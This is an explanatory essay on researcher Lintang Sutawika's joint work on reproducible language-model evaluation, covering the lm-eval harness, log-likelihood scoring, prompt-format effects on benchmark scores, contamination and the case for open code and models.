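# Lintang Sutawika on reproducible evaluation, open tools and how AI labs report results

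## Who Lintang Sutawika is and where these views are on record

Lintang Sutawika is a language-model researcher who is now a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. Sutawika helped maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), an open-source library for testing language models. The library comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models and code. It runs many benchmarks on many models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, researchers cite them as evidence that a method works, and officials draw on them when they consider rules for AI.

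Sutawika has set out views on how people should produce and report such scores in two joint works. Sutawika gave the tutorial *Challenges in LM Evaluation* (2024) with Hailey Schoelkopf, a fellow maintainer of lm-eval. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (the Lessons paper) is by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, with Sutawika as one of three lead authors. It first appeared in May 2024, and its authors revised it heavily in May 2026.

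The shared position is that a score means little unless other people can see how the evaluators got it and can reproduce it from what the developer has published. A score depends on the evaluation set-up as well as the model. The set-up is everything besides the model and the questions that affects the result, from the wording of the test to the way the evaluator extracts an answer from the model's text. If a developer publishes the score but keeps the set-up private, an outsider cannot tell whether a two-point lead over a rival comes from a better model or an easier test. Reproducibility is separate from validity, which is whether a benchmark's scores track the ability its designers had in mind. Sutawika and Schoelkopf warn that a measurement can be reliable without being valid.

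### From BigScience to Carnegie Mellon

Sutawika's earliest listed publication, *Data Processing Matters* (Sutawika and Cruz, 2021), describes the pair's entry in a machine-translation contest. They used an ordinary model and relied mainly on careful preparation of the training text. The entry ranked sixth overall and first in translating from Indonesian into Javanese. Sutawika also cofounded a startup that read text off document images and extracted information from it. The company Datasaur bought the startup in 2022.

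Sutawika then took part in BigScience, an open collaboration that built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. The BLOOM paper lists him among about 390 authors, and smaller groups wrote up parts of the work. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared designs at the scale of a billion parameters to decide how to use the full computing budget. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), with Sutawika as third author, trained multilingual models on many tasks with English instructions and found that the models could then do such tasks in other languages. The results of such comparisons depend on how the tester words each task, so BigScience members built software that ran one task under many wordings and showed how far the scores spread. The software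 later became part of lm-eval, as Biderman and colleagues recount in the May 2026 version of the Lessons paper.

At EleutherAI, Sutawika joined the team that maintained lm-eval. People who train models used the library often, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran its public Open LLM Leaderboard on it. Maintainers of such a tool see other people's evaluations break, and Sutawika and Schoelkopf count "seeing what can go horribly wrong" among their qualifications for teaching the subject.

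Sutawika has also worked on evaluation outside lm-eval, as third of ten authors on *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization* (Forde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper collected human ratings of summaries in English, Chinese and Indonesian and compared them with the usual automatic scores. The automatic scores were unreliable guides to quality, especially in Chinese and Indonesian. The dataset was a small pilot, so it gives better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

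Sutawika's research at Carnegie Mellon is about post-training, the stage that makes a model useful after it has learned from text. Sutawika is especially interested in tasks with many steps, where the model gets feedback only at the end. One way to help such a model is to have another model judge its attempts along the way. In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) tried this on reasoning in languages that are scarce in training data. They first trained a model on translated English solutions. Then they had it write several solutions to each problem, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare these in pairs and pick the one closer to an English reference solution that the model in training never saw. Each solution was rewarded for the share of its comparisons that it won, and also for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language. The trained model averaged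 61.91% accuracy over four benchmarks, against 55.87% for a version of the same base model that its developer had post-trained on about eight times as many examples.

This method is in some tension with the tutorial, where Sutawika and Schoelkopf caution that the best tools for checking free-form answers are the same models being evaluated. The reference solution partly avoids this problem because the judge compares two texts with a third and need not know the answer itself. Sutawika and colleagues still found that the judge's preferences could be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so they scored each solution by its overall win rate.

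In a second project, *CodeScout* (2026), joint first authors Sutawika and Aditya Bharat Soni and their colleagues trained models to search code with only a standard Unix terminal and find the files and functions a programmer would have to change to fix a reported bug. They scored each attempt by F1, which combines the share of the model's picks that were correct with the share of the correct locations it found. On the 500 problems in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 40.32 for functions, against 34.09 for a rival system with 32 billion parameters. The team released the models, code and data.

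The same results show how much scores can depend on the evaluation set-up. When the team ran two commercial models from 2025 in its own framework, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3.20 for finding files and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80. With an added reminder to submit an answer, they scored 78.18 and 82.01 on the same problems. Presumably both models had been finding the files but not submitting them through the required tool. The set-up also affects the paper's main comparison. Its summary table puts CodeScout's 40.32 for functions beside 43.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another team's framework, which makes the two look close. Sutawika and colleagues also report that Claude reached 61.78 in CodeScout's framework with the reminder, so readers can see that the gap depends on the set-up.

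### Statements made alone and statements made with others

Very little of the record on evaluation comes from Sutawika alone. On a personal web page, Sutawika describes a career, an interest in models as judges and a commitment to open-source work, but not how anyone should run or report an evaluation. Sutawika's Bluesky posts from November 2024 to June 2025 cover lectures, the history of the Transformer (the design behind current language models) and a new open dataset, but not evaluation methods. No published interview with Sutawika on the subject seems to exist. Threads on GitHub or X may contain more.

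That makes the 2024 tutorial the closest thing to a personal statement. Sutawika and Schoelkopf gave the two-hour session on 22 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings. According to ICML's abstract for *Challenges in Language Model Evaluations*, language models can make proper comparison "difficult, misleading, or near-impossible". The slides cover the basics of scoring, how it goes wrong, remedies and open research questions. They focus on models that answer a prompt directly and mostly leave agents, which act over many steps, to a closing look at future work. The title slide names both speakers, but no slide is attributed to either one. Schoelkopf had also given two talks on evaluation that June, one with a title close to that of the Lessons paper, so there is no good reason to credit any particular slide to Sutawika.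 The tutorial does show that Sutawika was willing to teach this material in public.

The Lessons paper is harder to attribute to any one person. It has thirty authors, of whom three (Stella Biderman, Schoelkopf and Sutawika) are marked as lead authors and four more as second authors. The May 2026 version doesn't say who wrote what, so any given sentence could have come from any of the thirty, though a lead author can fairly answer for the whole. The tutorial doesn't independently confirm the paper, since Sutawika and Schoelkopf modelled it loosely on the May 2024 version and cite that version on some two dozen slides. For anything new in the May 2026 version, the joint paper is the only source. That version still lists Sutawika under EleutherAI, although both of the research papers from earlier that year give Carnegie Mellon.

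### How evaluators score a language model

In one question from the tutorial, the model has to complete "The cow jumped over" with "the earth", "the hay", "the moon" or "the galaxy". Multiple choice is popular because a computer can easily mark answers chosen from fixed options. Free-form answers are harder to mark because people can express one idea in many different words, and no simple program can reliably tell whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

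The prompt is the text that the evaluator gives the model. It might be only the unfinished line, or it might list the four options under the letters A to D and end with "Answer:". Evaluators often put a few worked examples first, such as "Humpty Dumpty sat on a wall", to show the model the task and the format. This is called few-shot prompting, and prompting without examples is called zero-shot. The examples do not change the model itself, which processes them again each time as part of the prompt.

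A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To find out how likely the model thinks a whole answer is, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens or, what comes to the same thing, adds their logarithms:

log P(the moon | The cow jumped over) = log P(the | The cow jumped over) + log P(moon | The cow jumped over the)

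Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "moon" a probability of 0.5. The natural logarithms are about −0.51 and −0.69, so the log-probability of "the moon" is their sum, −1.20. If "hay" has a probability of only 0.01 after "the", the log-probability of "the hay" is −5.12. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the answer with the one closest to zero is the most likely. Log-likelihood scoring takes the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer, without having the model write anything.

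The method takes little computing time and always yields an answer. Sutawika and Schoelkopf also note that it makes the task artificially easy and that people rarely use a language model by giving it four options to rank. The alternative is to let the model generate text, one token at a time, and have a program search that text for the answer, for instance after the words "The answer is". This is closer to ordinary use but takes more computing time, and a correct answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong.

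How well a model handles either method depends on its training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Given "The cow jumped over", it will probably continue the rhyme, but if asked to choose a letter, it may write more quiz questions instead. A chat model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This difference can affect scores. In *Gained in Translation*, the base model that Sutawika and colleagues started from got 7.52% on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, where blind guessing would earn about 25%. A model that scores so far below chance has most likely failed to give its answers in the required form, so the score is weak evidence of how well it reads.

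Evaluators also need access to the model. If the developer lets people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, it is called an open model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and read its log-probabilities. (The training data and code may still be private.) Other models stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders reach them through an API, a service that takes in a prompt and sends back text. Many APIs do not provide the log-probabilities that standard benchmarks require, as Biderman and colleagues point out in the May 2026 version of the Lessons paper. For the cow question, an outside evaluator would then have to let the model write its answer and extract "the moon" from the response.

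## Reproducibility: why one benchmark can give one model several scores

A benchmark score is reproducible if an outsider with the same model and questions can rebuild the evaluation set-up and get the same number. Sutawika and Schoelkopf warn in the tutorial that a reproducible score is not necessarily valid. Suppose a model passes a reading test by picking whichever option shares the most words with the question. Its score would be the same every time but would be poor evidence of how well the model reads.

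Reproducible scores can also make an unfair comparison. If two models do best with different prompts, an evaluator could give both the same prompt, or give each its best one, or its worst. Anyone could reproduce the scores in each case, but different choices might favour different models. Sutawika and Schoelkopf put these options to their audience without choosing between them. They say that fairness often depends on the research question, such as which model needs the least memory or which learned most from a given amount of data.

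### The Key Problem

"Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "the city of Canberra, not Sydney" are all correct answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", but the best automatic tools for recognising this are the models being tested. The tutorial raised this difficulty, and Biderman and colleagues call it the Key Problem in the May 2026 version of the Lessons paper. The joint paper describes three ways of dealing with it and says that none is correct in general.

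One approach is to restrict the answers so that a simple program can mark them. Evaluators can use multiple-choice questions, force the model's output into a fixed form, or match it against a reference answer. For code, they can run the program on test cases, though Biderman and colleagues consider such practical checks rare. Restricting answers makes marking easy and repeatable, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which multiple-choice tests gave different results when scored by log-likelihood than when the model wrote its answer.

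Evaluators can instead have a language model judge free-form answers, but the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge assessed four models under five wordings of the same instructions. When it marked answers to reading questions as correct or incorrect, the models' ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Rankings were steadier for summaries and dialogue, but the top model still changed. The judge's agreement with human raters varied little between wordings.

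Human experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on student exams, cites evidence of disagreement going back to 1912, when teachers marking identical papers gave marks dozens of points apart. In one study it cites, 28 graders of computing coursework shared a rubric and showed almost no agreement. Individual graders were also inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. Coursework leaves more room for judgement than a short factual answer does, so these figures probably overstate how inconsistent human grading is on a typical benchmark.

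Sutawika has used a model judge to provide training rewards, which is compatible with the tutorial's caution as long as something other than the judge measures the result. In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika and colleagues checked the trained model's final answers against known correct ones, so bad rewards from the judge would have lowered the model's accuracy. They also showed the judge each pair of solutions in both orders, because such judges can favour an answer for its position. Adding the judge to training that already rewarded correct answers raised average accuracy by about four points. All of the gain came from mathematics, and accuracy on the two other tests fell slightly. In work written alone, Sutawika has also suggested using such judgements on tasks where it is unclear what to reward, while allowing that this may be naive. The caution applies in full to those tasks, because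 no answer key would expose the judge's mistakes.

### From log-probabilities to an answer

The main experiment in the Lessons paper needs no grader because it uses log-likelihood scoring. Biderman and colleagues describe the full procedure in the May 2026 version because few papers do. Here, *x* is the prompt and *y* is one possible answer, made up of *m* tokens numbered from 0 to *m* − 1.

1. Join the prompt and the answer, leaving off the answer's last token. To score "the moon", the evaluator gives the model "The cow jumped over the".
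2. Run the model once. At every position it produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the next one.
3. Convert the logits at the last *m* positions into log-probabilities.
4. Look up the log-probability of each token that the answer actually contains, and add them:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 0 to m − 1

Each option needs its own run of the model, unless every option is a single token, such as a letter from A to D. In that case, one run gives all the totals.

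Longer answers are at a disadvantage here, because each extra token can only lower the total. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the total by the answer's length, which they call normalisation. In an invented question with two options, option A has one token, four bytes (a byte stores one English letter) and a log-probability of −2.0. Option B has four tokens, 20 bytes and a log-probability of −4.0. A has the higher raw total, so it counts as the model's answer. Dividing by tokens leaves A at −2.0 and brings B to −1.0, so the answer becomes B. Dividing by bytes gives −0.5 for A and −0.2 for B, which also selects B. If B is correct, the model gets the mark with either kind of normalisation but loses it on the raw totals, even though its probabilities are the same.

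Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can treat the same answer differently from one model to the next, because models split text into tokens differently. The answer's length in bytes is the same for every model. A third correction subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, so that a phrase gets no credit simply for being common. Lm-eval offers the raw and per-byte versions as separate metrics, so readers of a paper that reports only "accuracy" have to guess which one it used.

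### Five models in two formats

The format of the prompt can matter far more. Biderman and colleagues tested five open models from 2022 and 2023, all since surpassed, on two benchmarks. ARC has school science questions, including a harder subset called ARC-Challenge, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from law to medicine. In cloze format, the prompt shows only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each possible answer. In MMLU-style format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator scores only the letter. For MMLU, they replaced the cloze format with a hybrid that lists the options but scores their text. None of the prompts included worked examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 95% intervals, which estimate how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar questions.

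| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, MMLU-style | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, MMLU-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.8 | 26.6 ± 2.5 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 ± 2.8 | 42.8 ± 2.8 | 39.8 ± 0.8 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.8 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 29.1 ± 0.8 | 25.4 ± 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.9 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 58.6 ± 0.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 2.2 | 59.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 0.7 |

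Switching ARC-Challenge to an MMLU-style format raised Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14. It also widened Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-2-7B from 6.6 points to 29.6.

The largest difference was on ARC-Easy, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze prompts and 26.5% with MMLU-style prompts, little better than guessing. Biderman and colleagues read the model's output and concluded that it was failing to follow the MMLU-style format. EleutherAI had built both the model and its training data, and Biderman and colleagues remark that they might have dismissed the data as "garbage" if MMLU-style prompts had been the early standard. Both scores are reproducible, but only the cloze score is much use as evidence of what the model knew about science.

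Biderman and colleagues also say that the choice of prompt changes the ranking of models, as Sutawika and Schoelkopf did in the tutorial. This table is weak evidence for that. The order is the same in every column, except that Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B swap places on ARC-Challenge. They are 2.2 points apart there in one format and 0.7 in the other, well within the error. Support for the claim about rankings has to come from other studies that the paper cites.

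### Three versions of MMLU

One of those studies began in 2023, when users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. Meta had adapted code from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard ran lm-eval. Hugging Face also tried a third version, from Stanford's HELM evaluation library.

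All three versions used the same questions and put five worked examples in the prompt. Their prompts differed slightly. For example, lm-eval left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model produce its most likely next token, so the model got no mark if some other token was more likely than any of the letters. Lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

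| Model | Berkeley | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Here the ranking does change. Falcon-40B came first of the eight models tested under lm-eval, 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA-65B, but third under the other two versions. Hugging Face gives no error ranges, but every MMLU interval in the Lessons paper is under one point either way, so random variation in the questions is unlikely to explain the change. The Berkeley and HELM scores agree closely although HELM is stricter, presumably because the five examples had taught most models to reply with a letter. The outlier was lm-eval, EleutherAI's own library. Its contributors then changed its version of MMLU to match the Berkeley code, so even "MMLU, run with lm-eval" is ambiguous without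 a version number.

### Evidence from newer models

The shared position that a bare score means little rests on two premises: small choices in the evaluation set-up change scores, and papers often omit those choices. The second can be checked by reading labs' reports, but the first has to be tested on models. If small choices no longer change scores, omitting them does little harm. The experiments above tested the effect of these choices only on models from 2022 and 2023.

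There is a serious argument that newer models' scores vary less from prompt to prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt on six benchmarks. With log-likelihood scoring on ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90%. When the models instead wrote their answers and another model compared these with the answer key, Gemma-2 averaged about 90%, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. Among four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different prompts also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where this correlation reached only 0.50.

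Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent fragility comes from crude scoring. If so, Biderman and colleagues' claim that language models "are not robust" is weaker, but the case for publishing the set-up is stronger, because the set-up includes the scoring rule. Under the least favourable prompt, a different way of collecting and marking answers raised Gemma's score by about 65 points. Better scoring does not have to involve a model grader. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the model grader's.

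Log-likelihood scoring is still not reliable with larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, in English and Spanish. Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase narrowed the gap between the results in the two languages, so part of that gap probably came from how the options were worded.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, also tested commercial models, using software built on lm-eval. They altered the prompts of established benchmarks without changing the correct answers. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Two set-ups are more likely to differ in stray quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt than in typos. These lowered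 the two commercial models' scores by less than two points, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6. Even a two-point effect matters when comparing models whose scores are that close. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of those changes may be noise.

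Some of the most dramatic figures come from a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version of it right. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems about twenty times each and tested eight open models of modest size. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school arithmetic problems as originally worded, but got only 38.2% right under every wording. This shows that a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model can reliably solve the problem. It does not mean that another wording of the test would have given Phi-4 a score of 38%, because even a model with an independent 95% chance on each of twenty wordings would get all twenty right only 36% of the time.

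The same holds for the strongest models of late 2026, to a lesser degree. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions. More chances to fail will always lower such a score, and the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong. Their measure also mixes random variation between tries with real differences between questions, so it is evidence about consistency in general more than about prompt format.

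The choices that most affect an agent's score may now be in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, passes back the results and decides when to stop. The reminder that transformed GPT-5's score in Sutawika's CodeScout project was one such choice. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. The effect on rankings varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similar the model rankings are across scaffolds, with higher values meaning more similar. The estimates range from 0.151 on a web browsing test, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The paper recommends running each model in several scaffolds to learn about the model itself. A company choosing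 a finished product can test the model and its scaffold as one system.

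## The case for open code, open outputs and open models

On a tutorial slide headed "Share, share, share!", Sutawika and Schoelkopf ask researchers to publish their evaluation code, the details of their method (including prompts), and the model's responses. In a footnote, they also recommend keeping an extra test set private. They say the field has no standard for what a complete report contains, and that even researchers who describe their set-up can easily leave out something important.

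### Code, prompts and responses

A reader who has the code can look up details that nobody thought to write down, such as whether a space follows "Answer:" or how the program found the answer in the model's text. In the May 2026 version of the joint paper, Biderman and colleagues warn that the prompts printed in papers are often wrong or hard to match to the code, because authors tidy them up for human readers. They ask researchers to identify the exact version of the code they ran and to disclose how much work they put into the prompts. Tuning a prompt for one model but not for its rivals makes the comparison unfair.

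Published responses let other people rescore a model without running it. If the scoring program searched for "The answer is B" and missed "B is correct", anyone with the responses can fix the program and recalculate the score, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. Testing a large model through an API can be expensive, so published responses also let people without large budgets do research on evaluation.

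Responses can also settle comparisons that scores alone leave open. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and score 80% and 78%. From the scores alone, the two-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so it could easily be luck. But if the responses show that the models were both right or both wrong on 960 questions, and that the better model got 30 of the other 40 right while the other model got 10, the margin falls to about 1.2 points and the gap is unlikely to be luck.

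Sutawika and Schoelkopf also advise against copying a rival model's score from another paper. Published scores collected in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) show why. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Llama-2-13B scored 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama-3-8B scored 60.2%. Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%, an 11-point lead for Llama-3-8B. Both sources used 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used the MMLU-style format. A researcher who took the older model's score from Meta and the newer one's from the leaderboard would have put the older model 7.4 points ahead.

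### Published tests in training data

One drawback of publishing a test is contamination. Developers train language models on text from all over the internet, and if that text includes test questions, a model may recall an answer that it was supposed to work out. The copied questions may be paraphrased, and Sutawika and Schoelkopf say that contamination is very difficult to detect and prove. Anyone who wants to cheat can also train a model on a public test deliberately. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models trained on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of Stanford's HELM.

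The tutorial cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new problems. Contamination would produce such a gap, although some of it could come from small differences in difficulty.

It is not always clear what counts as contamination. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory, announced a version of its OLMo model that scored 24 points higher on MMLU than its predecessor. Sutawika and Schoelkopf use this case to illustrate that a developer can get a good MMLU score by mixing examples of instructions and answers into the early training data. They say this is not cheating but does violate the assumptions behind the test.

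If a model does well on public test questions but much worse on private ones of the same kind, it has probably learned the public ones. The tutorial's verdict on private test sets is lukewarm: they "can help a bit, but…". Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, and testing a model through an API means sending the questions to its developer. Publishing responses can also worsen contamination by putting more answers online. The footnote's compromise is still sensible, since everyone can inspect the public score and the private one shows whether to trust it.

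### How lm-eval works

Few researchers would follow this advice if they had to rebuild every test themselves. EleutherAI built lm-eval in 2021 so that researchers could run any benchmark on any model with one library. Before that, according to Biderman and colleagues, anyone who wanted a thorough evaluation had to rewrite old tests, risking subtle mistakes, or get dozens of small libraries to work.

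Most benchmarks in lm-eval have a task file, a short text file that specifies where the questions come from, how to turn each into a prompt, what to score and how to calculate the result. In the files for the joint paper's MMLU experiment, one line determines whether the software scores the letters A to D or the full text of the options. Changing only that line changes Mistral-7B's MMLU score by ten points. Each task also has a version number, which the maintainers raise when a change affects scores. The software reports this number with the results, so other researchers can run the same version later.

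Lm-eval makes three kinds of request to a model. It can ask for the log-probability of a given answer, or for text that the model writes until it reaches a stopping point. It can also ask how well the model predicts a body of ordinary text. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but it depends on how the model splits the text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 16-byte phrase into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into eight and gives each 1/2. Both give the whole phrase a probability of 1/256, yet their perplexities are 4 and 2. Lm-eval therefore also reports bits per byte, which is the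 negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability divided by its length in bytes. Here that is 8/16, or 0.5, for both models.

Lm-eval lets users save every response, and they can try a few questions and read the output before they pay for a full run. It also reports a standard error with most scores. It does not check whether a benchmark is valid. Biderman and colleagues prefer some benchmarks to others, but they want researchers to be able to run any of them consistently.

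The library is still in active development. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.4.12, released on 11 May 2026. The record names Sutawika first among thirty creators but credits none of the listed changes to Sutawika, so it is weak evidence of a continuing role. Log-likelihood scoring does not let models reason in writing before they answer, and in this version lm-eval no longer allows it to be combined with the reasoning setting. Earlier versions accepted the combination and failed without warning.

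According to the project's package page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the library covers more than 60 benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants. In a preview of version 0.5, users can choose a prompt format by name when they start a run. For example, "arc_easy@cloze" runs the easier ARC questions in cloze format. This makes it easy to check whether a model still leads when the format changes.

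### Who decides what to test, and how

Lm-eval lets users choose their own benchmarks, so they can pick the ones that make their model look good. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, aims to prevent the gaps this can leave. It maps out the kinds of task and the qualities that an evaluation might cover, then selects a core set of 16 scenarios and seven categories of metric, so readers can compare the two and see what was left out. The paper calls HELM a "living benchmark" that would change with the technology, but this takes continuing work. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026, without adding features or leaderboard results.

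OLMES, from AI2, standardises how to evaluate models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Gu and colleagues specify the prompt, five hand-picked worked examples, which questions to use and how to correct for answer length, and they give reasons for their choices. On ARC-Challenge and two other benchmarks, they subtract the log-probability that an answer has without the question, because the options include unusual phrases, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". They let the format vary by model so that it does not hide a weaker model's ability. On ARC-Challenge, they report a cloze score for Falcon-7B and an MMLU-style score for Llama-3-8B. People can run OLMES inside lm-eval.

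Lm-eval needs its own defaults. In the May 2026 version of the joint paper, Biderman and colleagues base them on what model trainers do. An appendix to that version still says the aim is to match the paper that introduced each benchmark. These two rules often conflict because many benchmarks are older than prompting. Of the well-known benchmarks on the joint paper's timeline, researchers now run only MMLU and MATH as their creators described.

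Several of the joint paper's observations support using the evaluation set-up of the people who train models as the default. Many older benchmarks have no official version for today's models, and where one exists, its creators may have designed it around one particular model. Some companies have never released their models, so their published scores are the only ones available for comparison. Matching those companies' set-up makes the comparison less misleading.

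The drawback is that developers have an interest in the result. If they settle on a format that suits their own models, it would become the default for everyone else who uses lm-eval. GPT-NeoX-20B scored very differently in the two formats, which shows what a poor default could hide. Users can change the defaults, but that only partly solves the problem, because Biderman and colleagues themselves count on defaults to steer users towards good practice. Going back to the original papers would not remove the companies' influence either. When an older benchmark has no prompt, the rule in the appendix is to use the one from the first paper to include it, and for many tasks that is OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

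### Shared faults and gaming

When many people use one tool, its mistakes affect them all. In 2023, LLaMA's scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard had another problem besides the three implementations of MMLU. In a discussion on the leaderboard's page, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users reported that the leaderboard was running an old version of lm-eval with a tokenisation fault, and that a newer version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by around five points on average. One user said that LLaMA-65B would score 63.7 on the leaderboard after the fix, above Falcon-40B-Instruct, and that the corrected MMLU results agreed with Meta's paper. Another attributed the gain to two code changes together, so it is unclear how much of it came from tokenisation.

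Users traced the fault to how the software encoded the prompt and the answer. This is easy to get wrong because many models treat "moon" and " moon", with a space in front, as different tokens. If the software leaves the space at the end of the prompt, the model scores a sequence that was rare in its training data. Biderman and colleagues explain that lm-eval now moves such spaces to the start of the answer.

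Mistakes of this kind still turn up. Until version 0.4.12, lm-eval deleted bracketed text from the answers in the GPQA science test, which corrupted some mathematical expressions. On a reading test called RACE, it left out the body of the question. People who ran these versions could have reproduced one another's scores exactly, but the scores would still have been wrong. A shared public tool is still useful because one correction reaches all its users, and outsiders can find faults in the code. Outsiders did find a fault in the case of LLaMA, and Hugging Face then corrected the leaderboard. A company's private code could contain similar mistakes that no outsider would find.

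Developers can also raise a model's rank on a public leaderboard by tuning it to the leaderboard's format, a form of gaming that Biderman and colleagues discuss in the May 2026 version. Teaching a model like GPT-NeoX-20B the format could add a great deal to its score without teaching it any science. Open code makes this easier because developers can see exactly what to aim for. Hiding the format would be a poor remedy because outsiders could no longer check the scores. Testing in several formats, and on some private questions, would make gaming harder while still letting outsiders check the scores.

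### Open models

Open code is of limited use if nobody outside the company can run the model. Biderman and colleagues estimate that at least hundreds of studies became impossible to reproduce when OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024. If the responses were saved, people can re-score the old tests, but they can't ask the model a new question or try a different prompt. A company can also change a model behind an API without saying so, or add product features that alter its answers. People who have downloaded an open model can keep the same copy, rerun any test and read the log-probabilities, which many APIs don't provide.

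Even then, the results may not match. Lm-eval can run a model through different software, and the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* page warns that vLLM, a faster option, occasionally gives different output from Hugging Face's. The maintainers treat Hugging Face's library as the reference and provide a script for comparing the two. A complete report should therefore name the software that ran the model.

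Outsiders also need the training data, because weights alone do not reveal what a model learned from. In 2023, Sutawika, Biderman, Schoelkopf and others released Pythia, a family of 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on public data in the same order. The release included 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Researchers can test any snapshot with lm-eval to see when a model acquires an ability, then check what data it had been trained on by that point. Sutawika was also third author of a 2023 paper that used Pythia to study whether researchers can predict which passages a large model will memorise. Such work is directly relevant to contamination and would be very difficult without the training data.

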